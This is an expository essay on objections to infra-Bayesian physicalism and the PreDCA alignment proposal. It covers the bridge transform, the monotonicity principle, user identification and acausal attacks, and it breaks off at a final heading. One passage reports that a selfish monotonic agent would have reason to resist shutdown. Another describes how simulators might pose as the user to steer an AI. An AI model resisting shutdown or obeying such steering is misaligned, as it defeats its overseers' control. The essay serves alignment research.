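# Objections to infra-Bayesian physicalism and the PreDCA alignment proposal

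## What infra-Bayesian physicalism and PreDCA propose

Infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP) is a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason about a universe that contains the agent itself. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021. In 2022 Kosoy used the theory as the basis for PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), a proposal for AI alignment, the problem of making an advanced AI pursue what people want. Under PreDCA the AI would work out which agent in the universe is its user, infer what that agent wants, and pursue it. Kosoy is research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, according to the profile page *Vanessa Kosoy*. Both IBP and PreDCA belong to her wider research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda. PreDCA is still an informal sketch that nobody has built or tested, so the dispute about it concerns definitions, conjectures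 and arguments.

### The observer at the centre

The theory starts from a criticism of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, describes AIXI as a combination of familiar ideas. The agent begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and favours simple ones, meaning those whose predictions a short program can generate. It updates the prior on what it observes and acts to maximise expected utility.

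The important feature of AIXI's hypotheses for IBP is that each describes only which observations will follow which of the agent's actions. The laws of physics are therefore not a hypothesis that AIXI can hold, because they describe particles and fields and don't specify what any particular camera will record. Predicting that requires a "bridge rule" that finds the agent in the universe and translates field values into pixel values. The bridge rule is long and ugly, and AIXI has to count it as part of the theory, which then loses the brevity that physicists prize.

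In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (Filan, 2022), Kosoy gave an example of how an AIXI-like agent goes wrong. Someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel turns black. The agent now considers the hypothesis that physics works as usual until all the pixels are black, at which point a fundamental constant changes. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis at once, but the agent takes it seriously because "all pixels are black" takes very few bits to express in the language of pixels, so the exception adds almost nothing to the hypothesis's length.

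Kosoy calls this defect Cartesian privilege, meaning that the agent reasons as though it stood outside the universe and the universe were arranged around its senses. Such an agent cannot reason about where it came from. Evolution explains why we exist, and we count that as evidence for the theory, but the agent cannot use this evidence because its hypotheses begin with its own first observation. AIXI's utility also depends only on its observations, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many strangers have malaria.

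A defender of AIXI can reply that the bridge rule adds only a fixed number of bits, which an ideal predictor learns after a limited number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that this understates the difficulty for agents that have to act. Suppose an agent gets a reward only for typing the right n-bit password. The password adds just n bits to the description of the environment, but finding it takes on the order of 2^n attempts. This shows that extra bits can be hard to learn, but not that the bits of a bridge rule are hard to learn in this way. The towel case is the better argument, because the problem there is that the silly hypothesis takes too few bits to describe.

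### Choosing by the worst case

An agent inside the universe also faces what learning theorists call non-realizability, meaning that the true environment is not among its hypotheses. It cannot be among them if it includes the agent and much else. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) explains that no-free-lunch theorems rule out solving this problem by giving every conceivable environment some weight.

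Ordinary Bayesian learning has few guarantees in this situation. Kosoy gave Filan the example of a stream of bits in which the even-numbered bits follow a regular pattern and the odd-numbered ones follow some pattern that the agent's prior does not include. The agent may fail to learn even the regular pattern, because the odd bits keep disrupting the comparison between hypotheses, including the one that is right about the even bits.

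Infra-Bayesianism, the decision theory underlying IBP, deals with this by letting a hypothesis be a set of probability distributions. The agent assigns no probabilities to the distributions in the set, which is called Knightian uncertainty. It rates each action by its lowest expected utility under any of these distributions and picks the action with the highest rating.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A pays 10 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and the agent knows nothing more about that probability. Action B pays 4 for certain. The expected value of A is between 3 and 8. An infra-Bayesian agent compares A's worst-case expected value, 3, with B's 4, and picks B. A Bayesian who spread belief evenly over the range would put the probability at 0.55, value A at 5.5, and pick A.

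Expositions of the theory often describe the rule as a game against Murphy, an imagined adversary who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution that the hypothesis allows. If the true distribution is anywhere in the set, the agent's expected utility is guaranteed to be at least the worst-case value. Filan asked why the agent shouldn't average over the set instead, and Kosoy replied that any average returns to the Bayesian setting, where guarantees hold only for environments that match something in the prior. However, the rule can lead the agent to pass up a better option. If A pays out seven times in ten, the agent that sticks to B gives up 3 units of expected value on every choice.

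The agent applies the worst-case rule inside each hypothesis, but it also holds a prior over many hypotheses, some of which put a low ceiling on the probability of, for example, a stroke in the next few seconds. It can learn that such a hypothesis holds and plan accordingly. Kosoy has given this answer to the misreading that a worst-case agent would be paralysed by the possibility of a stroke. In the example above, suppose the agent also entertains the narrower hypothesis that A's probability lies between 0.6 and 0.7, and that it faces the same choice thousands of times. To do well under either hypothesis, it has to try A now and then. If A keeps succeeding about two times in three, the agent comes to rely on the narrower hypothesis, A's worst case rises to 6, and the agent switches to A. The worst-case rule still governs whatever the agent has no way of learning.

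### A hypothesis about physics and programs

IBP keeps this decision rule but changes what the hypotheses describe. The agent forms beliefs about the universe from what Kosoy calls a bird's-eye view, instead of directly predicting its own observations. Each hypothesis has two parts.

One part is a space of physical states, written Φ, which contains every history the universe could have. Each hypothesis may bring its own Φ, so that one can describe the world in quantum fields and another in tennis balls. The other part, written Γ, contains every way of assigning outputs to programs. In one member of Γ a program that computes the billionth digit of pi returns 7, and in another it returns 3. Mathematics allows only one answer, but an agent with limited computing power doesn't know which, and IBP treats the matter as one more thing to be uncertain about. (Some programs never halt and have no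 output. Kosoy and Appel give them one anyway, on the ground that the agent will never meet evidence either way.)

A hypothesis is then a joint belief about Φ and Γ, in the form of a set of distributions over pairs.[^1] Much of the theory depends on the belief being joint. Suppose a computer is about to print the result of a long calculation. The agent doesn't know the result or which number will appear on the screen, but it can be sure that the two will agree. In IBP, the universe running a computation means that physics and mathematics are linked in this way, and an operation called the bridge transform extracts these links from a hypothesis. Nobody has to enter the links by hand, because the prior includes hypotheses with all sorts of links and with none, and the agent narrows them down by experience.

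The agent finds itself in the same way. It knows its own source code, looks for places where the universe runs that code, and expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. This is meant to replace the bridge rule without making the hypothesis longer. The towel then stops being a problem, because a law of nature with an exception for when one particular camera goes dark is very long when written in terms of fields and particles, so the agent gives it a tiny prior probability.

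In IBP, a physicalist agent cares only about which computations the universe runs and what they output, and places no value on physical states as such. Readers may find this claim harder to accept than the rest of IBP. IBP restricts value in this way partly for a technical reason. Φ changes from one hypothesis to the next, so an agent that valued certain arrangements of matter would need a rule for recognising them in quarks, strings and whatever else physicists discover. That rule would be another bridge rule, with the same problems.

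A physicalist paperclip maximiser wants the universe to run a computation that simulates a world full of paperclips. A selfish agent wants the universe to run its own source code on pleasant inputs, and Kosoy's example is a nice bath and some really tasty food. Such agents therefore value a thing and a faithful simulation of it equally. Filan asked whether an agent could prefer either of two worlds, a quantum one containing a simulation of a classical universe or a classical one containing a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that it more or less could not. She said that some may find this objectionable, while others may find it liberating because it removes the question of what separates a simulated thing from a real one. The original form of IBP also included a stranger constraint, the monotonicity principle, under which running more computations can never make an outcome worse.

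### From the theory to an aligned AI

PreDCA uses this apparatus to direct an AI toward a person's values. Kosoy later called the core idea superimitation. An imitator of a weak chess player reproduces the player's blunders, whereas a superimitator infers that the player is trying to win and plays to win with all its own skill.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the procedure in its simplest form. The AI first lists the agents in each hypothesis in its prior. To do this, it uses IBP to identify the programs that the universe is running, and a separate measure, the agency score, to pick out the ones that behave as though they were pursuing some reasonably simple goal.

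Next the AI identifies the user among these agents. Kosoy suggests using cause and effect to do this. Early on, the user reads everything the AI prints and the AI watches the user through a camera, and no other agent interacts with the AI as closely. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains no user or more than one.

The AI then infers the user's utility function. Since an agent in this framework is a program, the AI can in principle consider what the program would do in situations that never came up, as well as the user's recorded behaviour. It bases the inference only on the user as he or she was before the AI had any influence, which removes the incentive to change the user into someone easier to please.

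Finally, the AI chooses the policy that maximises expected utility over the whole prior, counting in each hypothesis the utility of that hypothesis's own user. Suppose the AI gives probability 0.7 to a hypothesis whose user wants one thing and 0.3 to a hypothesis whose user wants another. A policy that gives the first user a utility of 10 and the second user 0 has an expected utility of 7, so the AI prefers it to a policy that gives each user 6. Kosoy doubts that this is the best way to combine the users' utilities. She proposes a further round in which the possible users strike a Nash bargain, a standard game-theory solution that maximises the product of the parties' gains, with the policy already chosen as the fallback if they don't agree.

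In the 2022 version, which gave PreDCA its name, the AI looked for its precursors, meaning agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It classified each precursor as human, malign or irrelevant, and rejected any hypothesis with a malign one. This was a defence against acausal attacks, in which an agent in some hypothetical universe simulates the AI's surroundings to steer it. The AI then assisted the remaining human precursors by following an aggregate of their utility functions. Later versions rely on the single user and the causal loop, and Kosoy hopes that they will not need an explicit filter for malign agents.

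Kosoy calls the result aligned if the AI approximately maximises the user's utility function as judged by the user's own beliefs. One would want the AI to know better than its user, and her answer is that it should start from the user's beliefs and then learn from more evidence than the user has. She also stresses that the steps specify what the AI should optimise, not the algorithm it would run, which does not exist yet.

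### Three targets and their critics

The 2023 overview renamed PreDCA to Physicalist Superimitation, and a later edit to that text changed the name to Computational Superimitation (COSI). Another edit renamed IBP to Formal Computational Realism. The new names fit the content better because the theory places all value in computations.

An objection may apply to the learning-theoretic agenda, to IBP or to PreDCA, and this distinction matters more than the names. The agenda, which Kosoy first set out in 2018, seeks a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Its 2023 statement lists five key problems: limits on computing power, guarantees of good performance in each particular environment, values that concern unobserved things, Cartesian privilege, and how to tell which systems are agents and what they want. IBP tries to solve the problem of Cartesian privilege and also offers an answer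 to the problem of values that concern unobserved things. PreDCA needs both IBP and a way to tell which systems are agents and what they want, and it makes further assumptions about users.

Objections to IBP therefore threaten PreDCA more than objections to PreDCA threaten IBP. If the AI cannot reliably pick out its user, PreDCA fails but IBP is unaffected. If IBP is wrong, PreDCA is in serious trouble but may be salvageable, because *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that superimitation can be studied without physicalism and sketches a variant that models the user as an ordinary observer-centred agent. The learning-theoretic agenda itself could survive the loss of both. Kosoy writes that Physicalist Superimitation "is not the main motivation" for it, and that the case for a theory of agents is much more robust than the case for this one application.

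Critics have objected to different parts of Kosoy's work. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (Soto, 2022), published in November 2022, criticizes the alignment proposal. Martín Soto wrote it as an addendum to a summary of PreDCA prepared for an application to a research training programme. He warned readers that it might misrepresent some of Kosoy's views and later added a pointer to her replies. David Matolcsi, who had studied infra-Bayesianism as one of Kosoy's mentees, published a mostly critical review in February 2023, chiefly about the decision theory and what it has achieved. Other objections come from commenters under the original posts.

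Nearly all of this took place on LessWrong, a discussion site, and its more technical sibling, the Alignment Forum, in posts and comment threads where Kosoy often replied. Few people took part, and several readers who wanted to assess IBP wrote that they could not follow the notation, so a lack of objections to a point is weak evidence that the point is sound. Dates also matter because Kosoy has revised her position. For example, the 2023 overview calls the monotonicity principle "a bizarre constraint on values", but an edit directly below reports a seemingly satisfactory solution.

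[^1]: Strictly, Kosoy and Appel use sets of measures whose total mass may be less than one, and they minimise losses, whereas this account is written in terms of maximising utilities. Neither difference affects the objections.

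## Which computations are running, and whether any can be bad

PreDCA uses the bridge transform to find its user, and a physicalist agent uses it to find itself. Kosoy told Filan that the agent can more or less ignore a hypothetical world if it doesn't find itself there. Critics object that the transform detects the wrong thing, and that its original form stops the agent from treating any computation as bad.

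### How the bridge transform works

The transform takes a joint hypothesis about physical states and program outputs and adds a third item, α, which is the set of assignments of outputs to programs that the physical state leaves open. A program counts as running if every assignment in α gives it the same output, and as not running if α still allows every output it could have.

The full definition uses sets of probability distributions, but the deterministic case shows the idea. In that case, a hypothesis is a list of the combinations of outputs and physical state that the agent considers possible. A set α can count as "all that physics leaves open" in a given state only if every member of α appears on the list with that state and α contains the true outputs.

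Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1 and a lamp shows the output, so the list contains only "0, lamp off" and "1, lamp on". When the lamp is on, α must be {1}, because "0, lamp on" isn't on the list, so the program is running. Now suppose the lamp has nothing to do with the program and all four combinations are on the list. When the lamp is on, α may be {0}, {1} or {0, 1}, so this hypothesis leaves open whether the program is running.

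A noisy lamp gives an intermediate result. Suppose the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the program's output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.3 (0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off"). Kosoy and Appel prove that, when the agent is otherwise completely uncertain about the output, this overlap is the highest probability the hypothesis allows for the program not running, so the program runs with probability at least 0.7.

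The transform only works if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output. If the agent were already sure that the output is 1, then {1} would be the only candidate for α whatever the lamp did, and the program would count as running. Kosoy's example is 2+2, which the universe would always count as running. She says that with an ordinary probability distribution over outputs, almost every program would count as running.

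This seems to make which computations are running depend on what the agent knows. Kosoy and Appel raise this worry and tentatively answer that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the universe, so the universe now contains that fact, and other agents who know about the learner should agree. They had no formal theory of this. An aligned AI would need one, or something like it, because the AI and its user must agree about which computations are running in order to value the same things.

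### Information about a program, or the program itself

Soto objects that the transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about, which can differ from the programs that are running.

His example has two programs. One searches for a model of a formal theory (a mathematical structure in which the theory's axioms hold), which would show that the theory is consistent. The other searches for a contradiction, which would show that the theory is inconsistent. At most one search can succeed, so an agent that knows some logic will leave "both succeed" off its list. (Soto notes that one can build the same example from programs that are certain to halt.) If a computer runs only the search for a model and finds one, this also settles the output of the other search, so the transform counts both programs as running.

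Marcus Ogren, who later revised IBP's definitions, uses 7×9 to show how broad the notion of a running computation is. The computation is running if anyone enters it into a working calculator, does it in their head, or has ever arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

Soto thought this feature was too natural a part of the framework to patch, and that removing it would take a theoretical breakthrough. Kosoy didn't try to remove it. In her view, any program functionally equivalent to an uploaded human is also an uploaded human.

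Soto then gave a harder version of the example. One program searches for a model of a theory. Another simulates a room containing a person and a computer, and the computer gives the person an electric shock if it finds a contradiction in the theory. The second program outputs one bit, which records whether the person screamed. The two programs' outputs are opposites, so either one determines the other. The question is whether running the logical search also creates a person who may be in pain.

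Kosoy answered that it doesn't. If a person is in the room, real or simulated, many other computations are running too, namely everything the person's mind outputs along the way. The logical search fixes only the final bit. It doesn't contain the information needed to rearrange it into a program that outputs the person's thoughts, and the transform won't count the rearranged program as running. Soto accepted this.

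Accepting it seems right for the cases that matter most, since a mind has an enormous number of intermediate outputs and an unrelated program is very unlikely to determine them all.

Under the transform, however, anything that fixes all the same outputs as a person counts as that person, apparently including a giant table of the person's responses. The transform doesn't detect physical processes, so readers who think consciousness depends on how a brain produces its outputs will still object.

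### Counting copies

Soto also pointed out that in IBP, the number of times a computation is running is not well defined. The set α records whether the universe determines an output, and a second computer doing the same calculation determines no new outputs. So running a simulation of a happy person on a thousand machines is worth as much as running it on one.

There are reasons to think this is correct. Even Matolcsi asks whether simulating torture is twice as bad on a computer that double-checks every step, which in effect runs the program twice in parallel. He also asks whether it would be worse on a computer with wider wires. If the answer to both is no, it is hard to say why running the simulation on two separate computers would be twice as bad.

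Soto grants that Kosoy has valid philosophical arguments here, but objects to PreDCA because the user may well believe that copies matter, even if they don't. An AI that has to express the user's values in IBP's terms cannot represent that belief directly, and may infer something distorted instead. Soto would prefer not to build one view of computation into the AI's architecture while people are still so confused about the subject. This objection applies whichever view of copies is true, so it is harder to answer than a disagreement about ethics.

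### Why more computation could never be worse

In the example of the unrelated lamp, {0} and {1} were as acceptable as {0, 1}. In general, if α passes the test, so does every smaller set that still contains the true outputs, because each of its members has already passed. A smaller α means that physics determines more outputs, so more programs are running. A hypothesis in the original IBP can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't.

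Kosoy and Appel wanted this property because a more detailed description of the world should only narrow down what the agent considers possible. Someone who looks more closely may find small-scale features that depend on further computations, so a coarse description has to leave room for computations that nobody has noticed yet.

The trouble comes from combining this with the worst-case rule. Murphy may choose any of the smaller sets, so he can always assume that the bad computations are already running somewhere. Whatever utility function U one starts with, the agent acts as if it had this one instead:

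U_min(α) = the lowest value of U(β), over all sets β within α that contain the true outputs.

Adding computations shrinks α and leaves Murphy fewer sets to choose from, so it can never lower U_min. This is the monotonicity principle.

Kosoy explained the principle with an agent that can have only two experiences, being in a green room and being in a red room, and cares about nothing else. She gave no numbers, but suppose for illustration that the green experience is worth +1 and the red one −3, and that the values add up.

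| Experiences the agent knows to be running | Value if nothing else is running | Worst case if Murphy may add more |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −3 |
| Green only | +1 | −2 |
| Red only | −3 | −3 |
| Both | −2 | −2 |

Creating the red experience leaves the worst case at −3 if green isn't running and at −2 if it is, so the agent loses nothing by creating it, even though it values the experience at −3. Creating the green experience raises the worst case by 1 whether or not the agent creates the red one. The agent has no reason to seek out red rooms, but it will create one for any small benefit.

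It follows, oddly, that the destruction of everything is always the worst possible outcome, and that adding a separate world can never make things worse, however miserable its inhabitants are. It also follows that death is the worst outcome for a selfish agent, and Kosoy and Appel note that this gives such an agent a reason to resist being shut down.

Most people can imagine lives and worlds that are worse than nothing. When a commenter asked how IBP could then model humans, Kosoy replied, "The short answer is, I don't know." A year after publishing the theory, she called this conflict the strongest objection to it.

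She and Appel had offered some possible solutions. They considered the most plausible to be that perfect physicalists must obey the principle but humans aren't perfect physicalists. This may save IBP as a theory of ideal agents, but it is awkward for PreDCA, which has to describe a human user's values. They also suggested that an agent can never be certain that death is the end, so it will rank death above the worst case because of possible afterlives. That seems a strained explanation for preferring death to torture, since people who expect no afterlife often have the same preference.

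They also argued that the practical harm might be small. An AI that learns its user's utility function and pursues the monotonic version will choose wrongly between the destruction of everything and a future worse than destruction. But if those are the only options left, something has already gone terribly wrong. The AI may also choose wrongly about creating several disconnected worlds, some good and some bad, but it would usually have no reason to create the bad ones.

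Kosoy and Appel give an exception in a footnote. An AI that serves several users might make a separate world for each, and one user's world might contain things that another considers atrocities. This case is uncomfortably close to the 2022 version of PreDCA, in which the AI followed an aggregate of many people's utility functions. Kosoy and Appel also cautioned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

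### Torture and ice cream

Matolcsi argued in April 2023 that the problem extends from IBP to infra-Bayesianism itself. He claimed that infra-Bayesianism leads to the monotonicity principle under the moral assumption that each extra copy of the same suffering matters less than the one before.

He imagines offering an infra-Bayesian agent a deal in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a new person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks, so it assumes that a vast number of copies of this torture are already going on there and that one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't assume that children are already eating ice cream there, because that would be good, so it takes the deal.

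The agent's choice depends on the assumption that badness grows more slowly than the number of copies. Suppose that n copies of the torture are a million times √n units bad, and that the ice cream is worth 1 unit. If no copies exist, the torture adds a million units of badness and the agent refuses. If 10^18 copies already exist, one more adds about 0.0005 units and the agent accepts. If badness instead grew in proportion to the number of copies, the new torture would add a million units in either case. Matolcsi accepts that this would avoid the problem, but IBP cannot adopt it without major changes, since exact copies don't count at all in IBP.

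A Bayesian can also believe that the universe is large enough to contain many copies of everything. But Matolcsi sees no reason why such a universe would contain more copies of the torture than of the ice cream, so the Bayesian can still refuse. The infra-Bayesian agent accepts because it assumes the unobserved parts of the universe contain only bad things.

Kosoy replied that the argument depends on Knightian uncertainty that allows anything to be simulated somewhere, which IBP assumes but infra-Bayesianism doesn't require. She made that assumption because it gives hypotheses good mathematical properties when the agent moves to a more detailed description of the world. She conjectured that these properties matter for learning, but didn't know whether they were necessary.

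This reply narrows Matolcsi's claim without removing the problem. An infra-Bayesian agent could start with hypotheses under which quarks contain no torture, and it would refuse the deal if it relied on them. But it's unclear how the agent could learn that such a hypothesis is true, because it cannot observe the places in question.

Kosoy also mentioned an alternative, "transcartesian" agents, which would treat the user as having the privileged standpoint that IBP denies to the AI. She said she wasn't proposing to build a powerful AI on the first philosophical assumptions that came to mind. Matolcsi strongly opposes the argument that a monotonic AI would do little harm in practice because creating suffering uses up resources that could create happiness.

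### Removing the constraint

Kosoy later sketched a version of IBP without the monotonicity principle. Ogren published full definitions and proofs in April 2025 and credits Kosoy with the mathematics.

In the new version, a hypothesis is directly about program outputs and α, the set of outputs that physics leaves open, and it must meet two conditions. The true outputs must belong to α, as before. If the hypothesis allows a particular α, it must also allow any member of that α to be the truth. In Ogren's example, a hypothesis cannot include the knowledge that 7×9 is 63 unless something computes 7×9. Neither condition forces a hypothesis to allow the smaller sets too, so a hypothesis can now rule out that a program is running.

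Ogren defines a "conservative" bridge transform to derive such hypotheses from physics, and calls the original transform "liberal". The conservative transform keeps only the largest sets α that the liberal one allows, then adds whatever the second condition requires. Kosoy interprets this to mean that a program runs only if the hypothesis contains a reason why it must.

A lamp that shows the program's output still proves that the program is running. With the unrelated lamp, α must now be {0, 1}, so the program isn't running. In the two-room example, Murphy can no longer add a red room for no reason, and the middle column of the table applies. Creating a red room when neither experience is running now takes the agent from 0 to −3, as it should.

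The change permits agents to treat computations as bad, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. The new definitions still allow the old hypotheses, under which anything might be running, and an agent that relied on one of those would accept Matolcsi's deal. The change also doesn't address Soto's other objections. Logically equivalent programs still run together or not at all, and exact copies still don't count. Ogren notes an improvement for selfish agents whose copies have different experiences. The original construction considered only the best-off copy, whereas the new one allows many other ways of weighing the copies.

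The conservative transform gives up a property called refinement, under which ruling out possibilities should never introduce new ones. Ogren's counterexample is essentially one program, one possible physical state, and an agent that knows nothing about the program's output. Under the transform, the program isn't running, so complete ignorance becomes confidence that computations and physics are unconnected. If the hypothesis is narrowed by adding that the output is 1, only {1} fits, so the program is running, which the broader hypothesis had excluded.

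Kosoy and Appel had foreseen this drawback. In their 2021 post, they considered escaping monotonicity by keeping only the largest sets, but rejected the idea because it breaks refinement and would probably damage the agent's ability to learn. The conservative transform combines that idea with the step that makes the results satisfy the second condition. Soto's expectation that escaping monotonicity would need a breakthrough therefore looks too pessimistic, but the worry about learning remains. Kosoy still holds that an agent can learn that a program is running but cannot confidently learn that one isn't. An agent's belief that no torture is hidden inside quarks would then rest on its starting assumptions rather than evidence.

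IBP lacks a learning theory for physicalist agents, which Ogren calls its biggest remaining hole, so it is hard to judge how much this matters. Nobody had proved a regret bound for such agents when he wrote. Several proofs in IBP's treatment of quantum mechanics also use the monotonicity principle, and Ogren lists reworking that treatment as a direction for research.

Soto and Matolcsi wrote before these definitions appeared, so their complaints about monotonicity concern the older version. In May 2026, LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index of posts still showed no comments on Ogren's post, though critics may have responded elsewhere.

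## Finding the user and inferring what the user wants

Once the AI has worked out which programs are running, it must decide which one is the agent it should serve, and then infer what that agent wants. The candidates include the person at the keyboard, that person's colleagues, other AIs and possibly some animals.

### Precursors

The 2022 version counts an agent as a precursor if it could have prevented the AI from existing, and many agents meet this test. The programmer who started the AI does, because she could have chosen not to start it, but so do her manager and her parents. Kosoy acknowledged that the AI might end up assisting any human who ever lived, and maybe some hominids.

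The test excludes agents whose existence depends on what the AI does. Without that exclusion, the AI could create an agent that is easy to please and treat it as the user.

The test can also miss a real precursor. If a hypothesis implies that the programmer was certain to start the AI, then supposing that she didn't start it contradicts the hypothesis, and infra-Bayesian counterfactuals fail. Kosoy suggested also applying the test to vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave the programmer's choice open. She listed possible holes in the definition of a precursor among her main concerns about the proposal.

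Kosoy hoped to sort the precursors into human, malign and irrelevant ones using the agency score, estimates of each agent's computing resources, a rough neuroscientific model of humans and whatever people know about other AIs. She had no concrete plan for building such a classifier. Soto doubted that a model of human cognition would help much, because an attacker in a hypothetical universe can be very similar to a human. Kosoy replied that she no longer thought the model was necessary, since she now had a different way to find the user.

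### The causal loop

The later rule is based on how quickly and reliably two agents affect each other. The AI estimates how much another agent's observations would reveal about a random action the AI took, and how soon. The person at the screen sees every character the AI prints, so that person's observations reveal almost everything. The AI also estimates how much its own observations would reveal about a random action by the other agent, and how soon. This is less clear-cut, because a camera doesn't record every nerve signal in the user's brain.

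For example, the user might read the AI's output and answer within ten seconds, while a colleague reads the transcripts and responds the next day. If the threshold is one minute, only the first person counts as a user.

The rule makes the physical set-up important. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy warns that the room must not contain other agents, or we risk "the AI version of 'The Fly'", a film in which a scientist's experiment merges him with an insect. Discarding every hypothesis without exactly one user is also dangerous. If a second person is in the room, or the threshold for agency is low enough for an insect to pass, the true hypothesis contains two users. The AI then discards it and acts on whatever false hypotheses remain.

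### Simulators that pose as the user

The rule also has to withstand acausal attacks, which Kosoy associates with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. An AI that believes it may be in a simulation has a reason to do what the simulators want. One commenter objected that no safety proposal could work if we really lived in an adversary's simulation. Soto replied that the attack only requires the AI to find this hypothesis plausible.

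An observer-centred AI like AIXI may find it very plausible that it is in a simulation. Suppose the true laws of physics and the simulators' laws each take 1,000 bits to describe. In our universe, the bridge rule that locates the AI's camera takes another 500 bits. The simulators can display the AI's observations somewhere easy to specify, so their bridge rule takes only 50 bits. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior probability, so the AI favours the simulation hypothesis by a factor of 2^450. A physicalist AI needs no bridge rule, so the two hypotheses start out about equally probable. Kosoy and Appel claim roughly this for IBP. Acausal attacks remain possible, but the malign hypotheses are no longer far more probable than the true one.

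Soto questioned whether the causal loop would keep the simulators out. A simulator could get a tighter loop with the AI than the simulated human has by slowing the simulation down, reading the AI's outputs before the human does, and responding through tiny changes in what the AI perceives. Kosoy answered that the AI doesn't automatically take the agent with the tightest loop as its user. If the simulator and the human are both inside the threshold, the hypothesis has two users and the AI discards it.

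Soto then asked whether the simulator could also push the human outside the threshold. Kosoy said no, because the simulation has to match the AI's observations or they will refute it. The AI observes itself responding to the user and the user responding to it, so the simulation must compute that loop too. Soto pointed out that the AI doesn't observe everything, and that a simulator could introduce delays in places the AI knows little about, such as parts of the user's brain. Kosoy replied that a user whose information arrives slightly late is still inside the threshold.

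Kosoy was more concerned about her own objection that the simulation might contain only a coarse version of the user, good enough to fool the AI's sensors but too crude to register as an agent. The simulator would then be the only user. She suggested letting coarsely simulated agents count as candidate users. She also thought that any simulation good enough to fool the AI might have to contain a real agent with similar goals, in which case no fix would be needed.

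Both suggestions are guesses. The first, a looser standard for agents, would let more crude simulations of the user count as agents, but it would also make it more likely that something else in the real room qualifies. If that happened, the AI would discard the true hypothesis.

### Can anyone rule out every attack?

Soto's main worry, a more general one, was that searching the AI's hypotheses for malign ones could be about as hard as the original problem of searching the space of possible AI programs for a safe one. The hypothesis space has to be enormous to include a good description of the world, and the AI's actions depend on which hypotheses it believes, so someone has to rule out every malign one.

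Kosoy replied that a large number of possible attacks doesn't make defence impossible. Cryptographers can prove that some protocols resist every attack within a specified model, assuming widely believed conjectures about which problems are hard to compute. They don't have to list the attacks to do this. She hoped to turn her informal arguments about PreDCA into a theorem of this kind.

Soto conceded the point, and the analogy does answer the argument from sheer numbers. But cryptographers can prove such results because they have defined exactly what an attacker can do and what counts as a break. PreDCA doesn't yet have exact definitions of a user, a coarse agent or a malign hypothesis.

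The theorem would probably rest on Kosoy's Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, which says that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. An earlier version compared the conjecture to Aumann's agreement theorem, which shows that Bayesians with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree about the probability of an event.

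Observer-centred agents can disagree even when they see almost the same things. Suppose Alice is much more powerful than Bob. Simulators have more to gain from influencing her, so she should take the possibility of being in a simulation more seriously than he does. But if both are physicalists and Alice watches Bob closely, anyone who simulates her surroundings must also simulate Bob. Bob expects to experience whatever any running copy of his program experiences, so he has as much reason as Alice to think he is in the simulation.

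If this relation holds between the AI and its user, the AI won't believe in simulators that the user would dismiss on the same evidence. The AI could still adopt a malign hypothesis, but only if the user should believe it too.

Nobody has proved the conjecture, and several of its terms are unclear. IBP has no general rule for updating beliefs, so the conjecture still needs a definition of two agents reaching similar beliefs. It also requires the user to be a physicalist agent, and Kosoy leaves open whether the user is one. The AI's prior may differ from the user's, which matters when a mistake is irreversible because the AI gets no chance to learn from it.

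In 2022 Kosoy thought the two agents might also need similar utility functions. That would make the argument circular, since the AI is supposed to learn the user's utility function by identifying the user correctly. She said this could reduce the argument to "a useless tautology", though she thought the circularity might be resolvable. The 2023 statement of the conjecture omits this condition.

### Scoring possible goals

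Suppose the AI has found its user. It treats the user as a program with a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation. It then gives each possible utility function U a weight:

weight of U = 2^(−K(U)) / P(U)

K(U) is the description complexity of U in bits. P(U) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy scores at least as high on U as the user's policy. Simple goals get a high weight, as do goals at which the user does much better than chance.

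It is easier to work with the logarithm of the weight:

score of U = log₂(1/P(U)) − K(U)

A program's agency score is the highest score that any utility function achieves for it. The functions that reach or come close to this score are the candidates for the program's utility function.

Soto illustrates the trade-off with Alice, who picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a large basket. "Pick these four things in this order" fits her behaviour perfectly but is long. "Pick red things" also fits and is much shorter.

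A commenter objected that the method could select a utility function that rewards acting exactly as the user's brain does. An AI that adopted it would reproduce the user's mistakes. Whether this happens depends on how one draws the random policies.

Suppose a policy takes 1,000 bits to specify and every policy is equally likely. The user's policy is regular enough to compress to 600 bits, so the copy function, which rewards only that policy, is also about 600 bits long. The user's real goal takes 100 bits to specify, and one policy in 2^300 achieves it as well as the user does.

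The alternative is to draw policies from a simplicity prior, which makes short policies more likely. The user's own policy then has a probability of about 2^−600. Good policies for the real goal also become more common, and we can suppose their total probability is 2^−250, which could happen if the shortest program that does as well as the user consists of the 100-bit goal and a 150-bit planning method.

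| Utility function | Score if all policies are equally likely | Score under a simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the user exactly | 1,000 − 600 = 400 | 600 − 600 = 0 |
| The user's real goal | 300 − 100 = 200 | 250 − 100 = 150 |

The objection is therefore correct for uniformly random policies, where the copy function beats the real goal by 200 bits. Under a simplicity prior, the copy function gains nothing because its length cancels the rarity of the one policy it rewards. Kosoy and Appel had already recommended a simplicity prior in 2021. The cancellation doesn't depend on which programming language is used to measure length, as long as it is the same for utility functions and policies. The real goal's score can still vary with the language.

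### Does behaviour reveal values?

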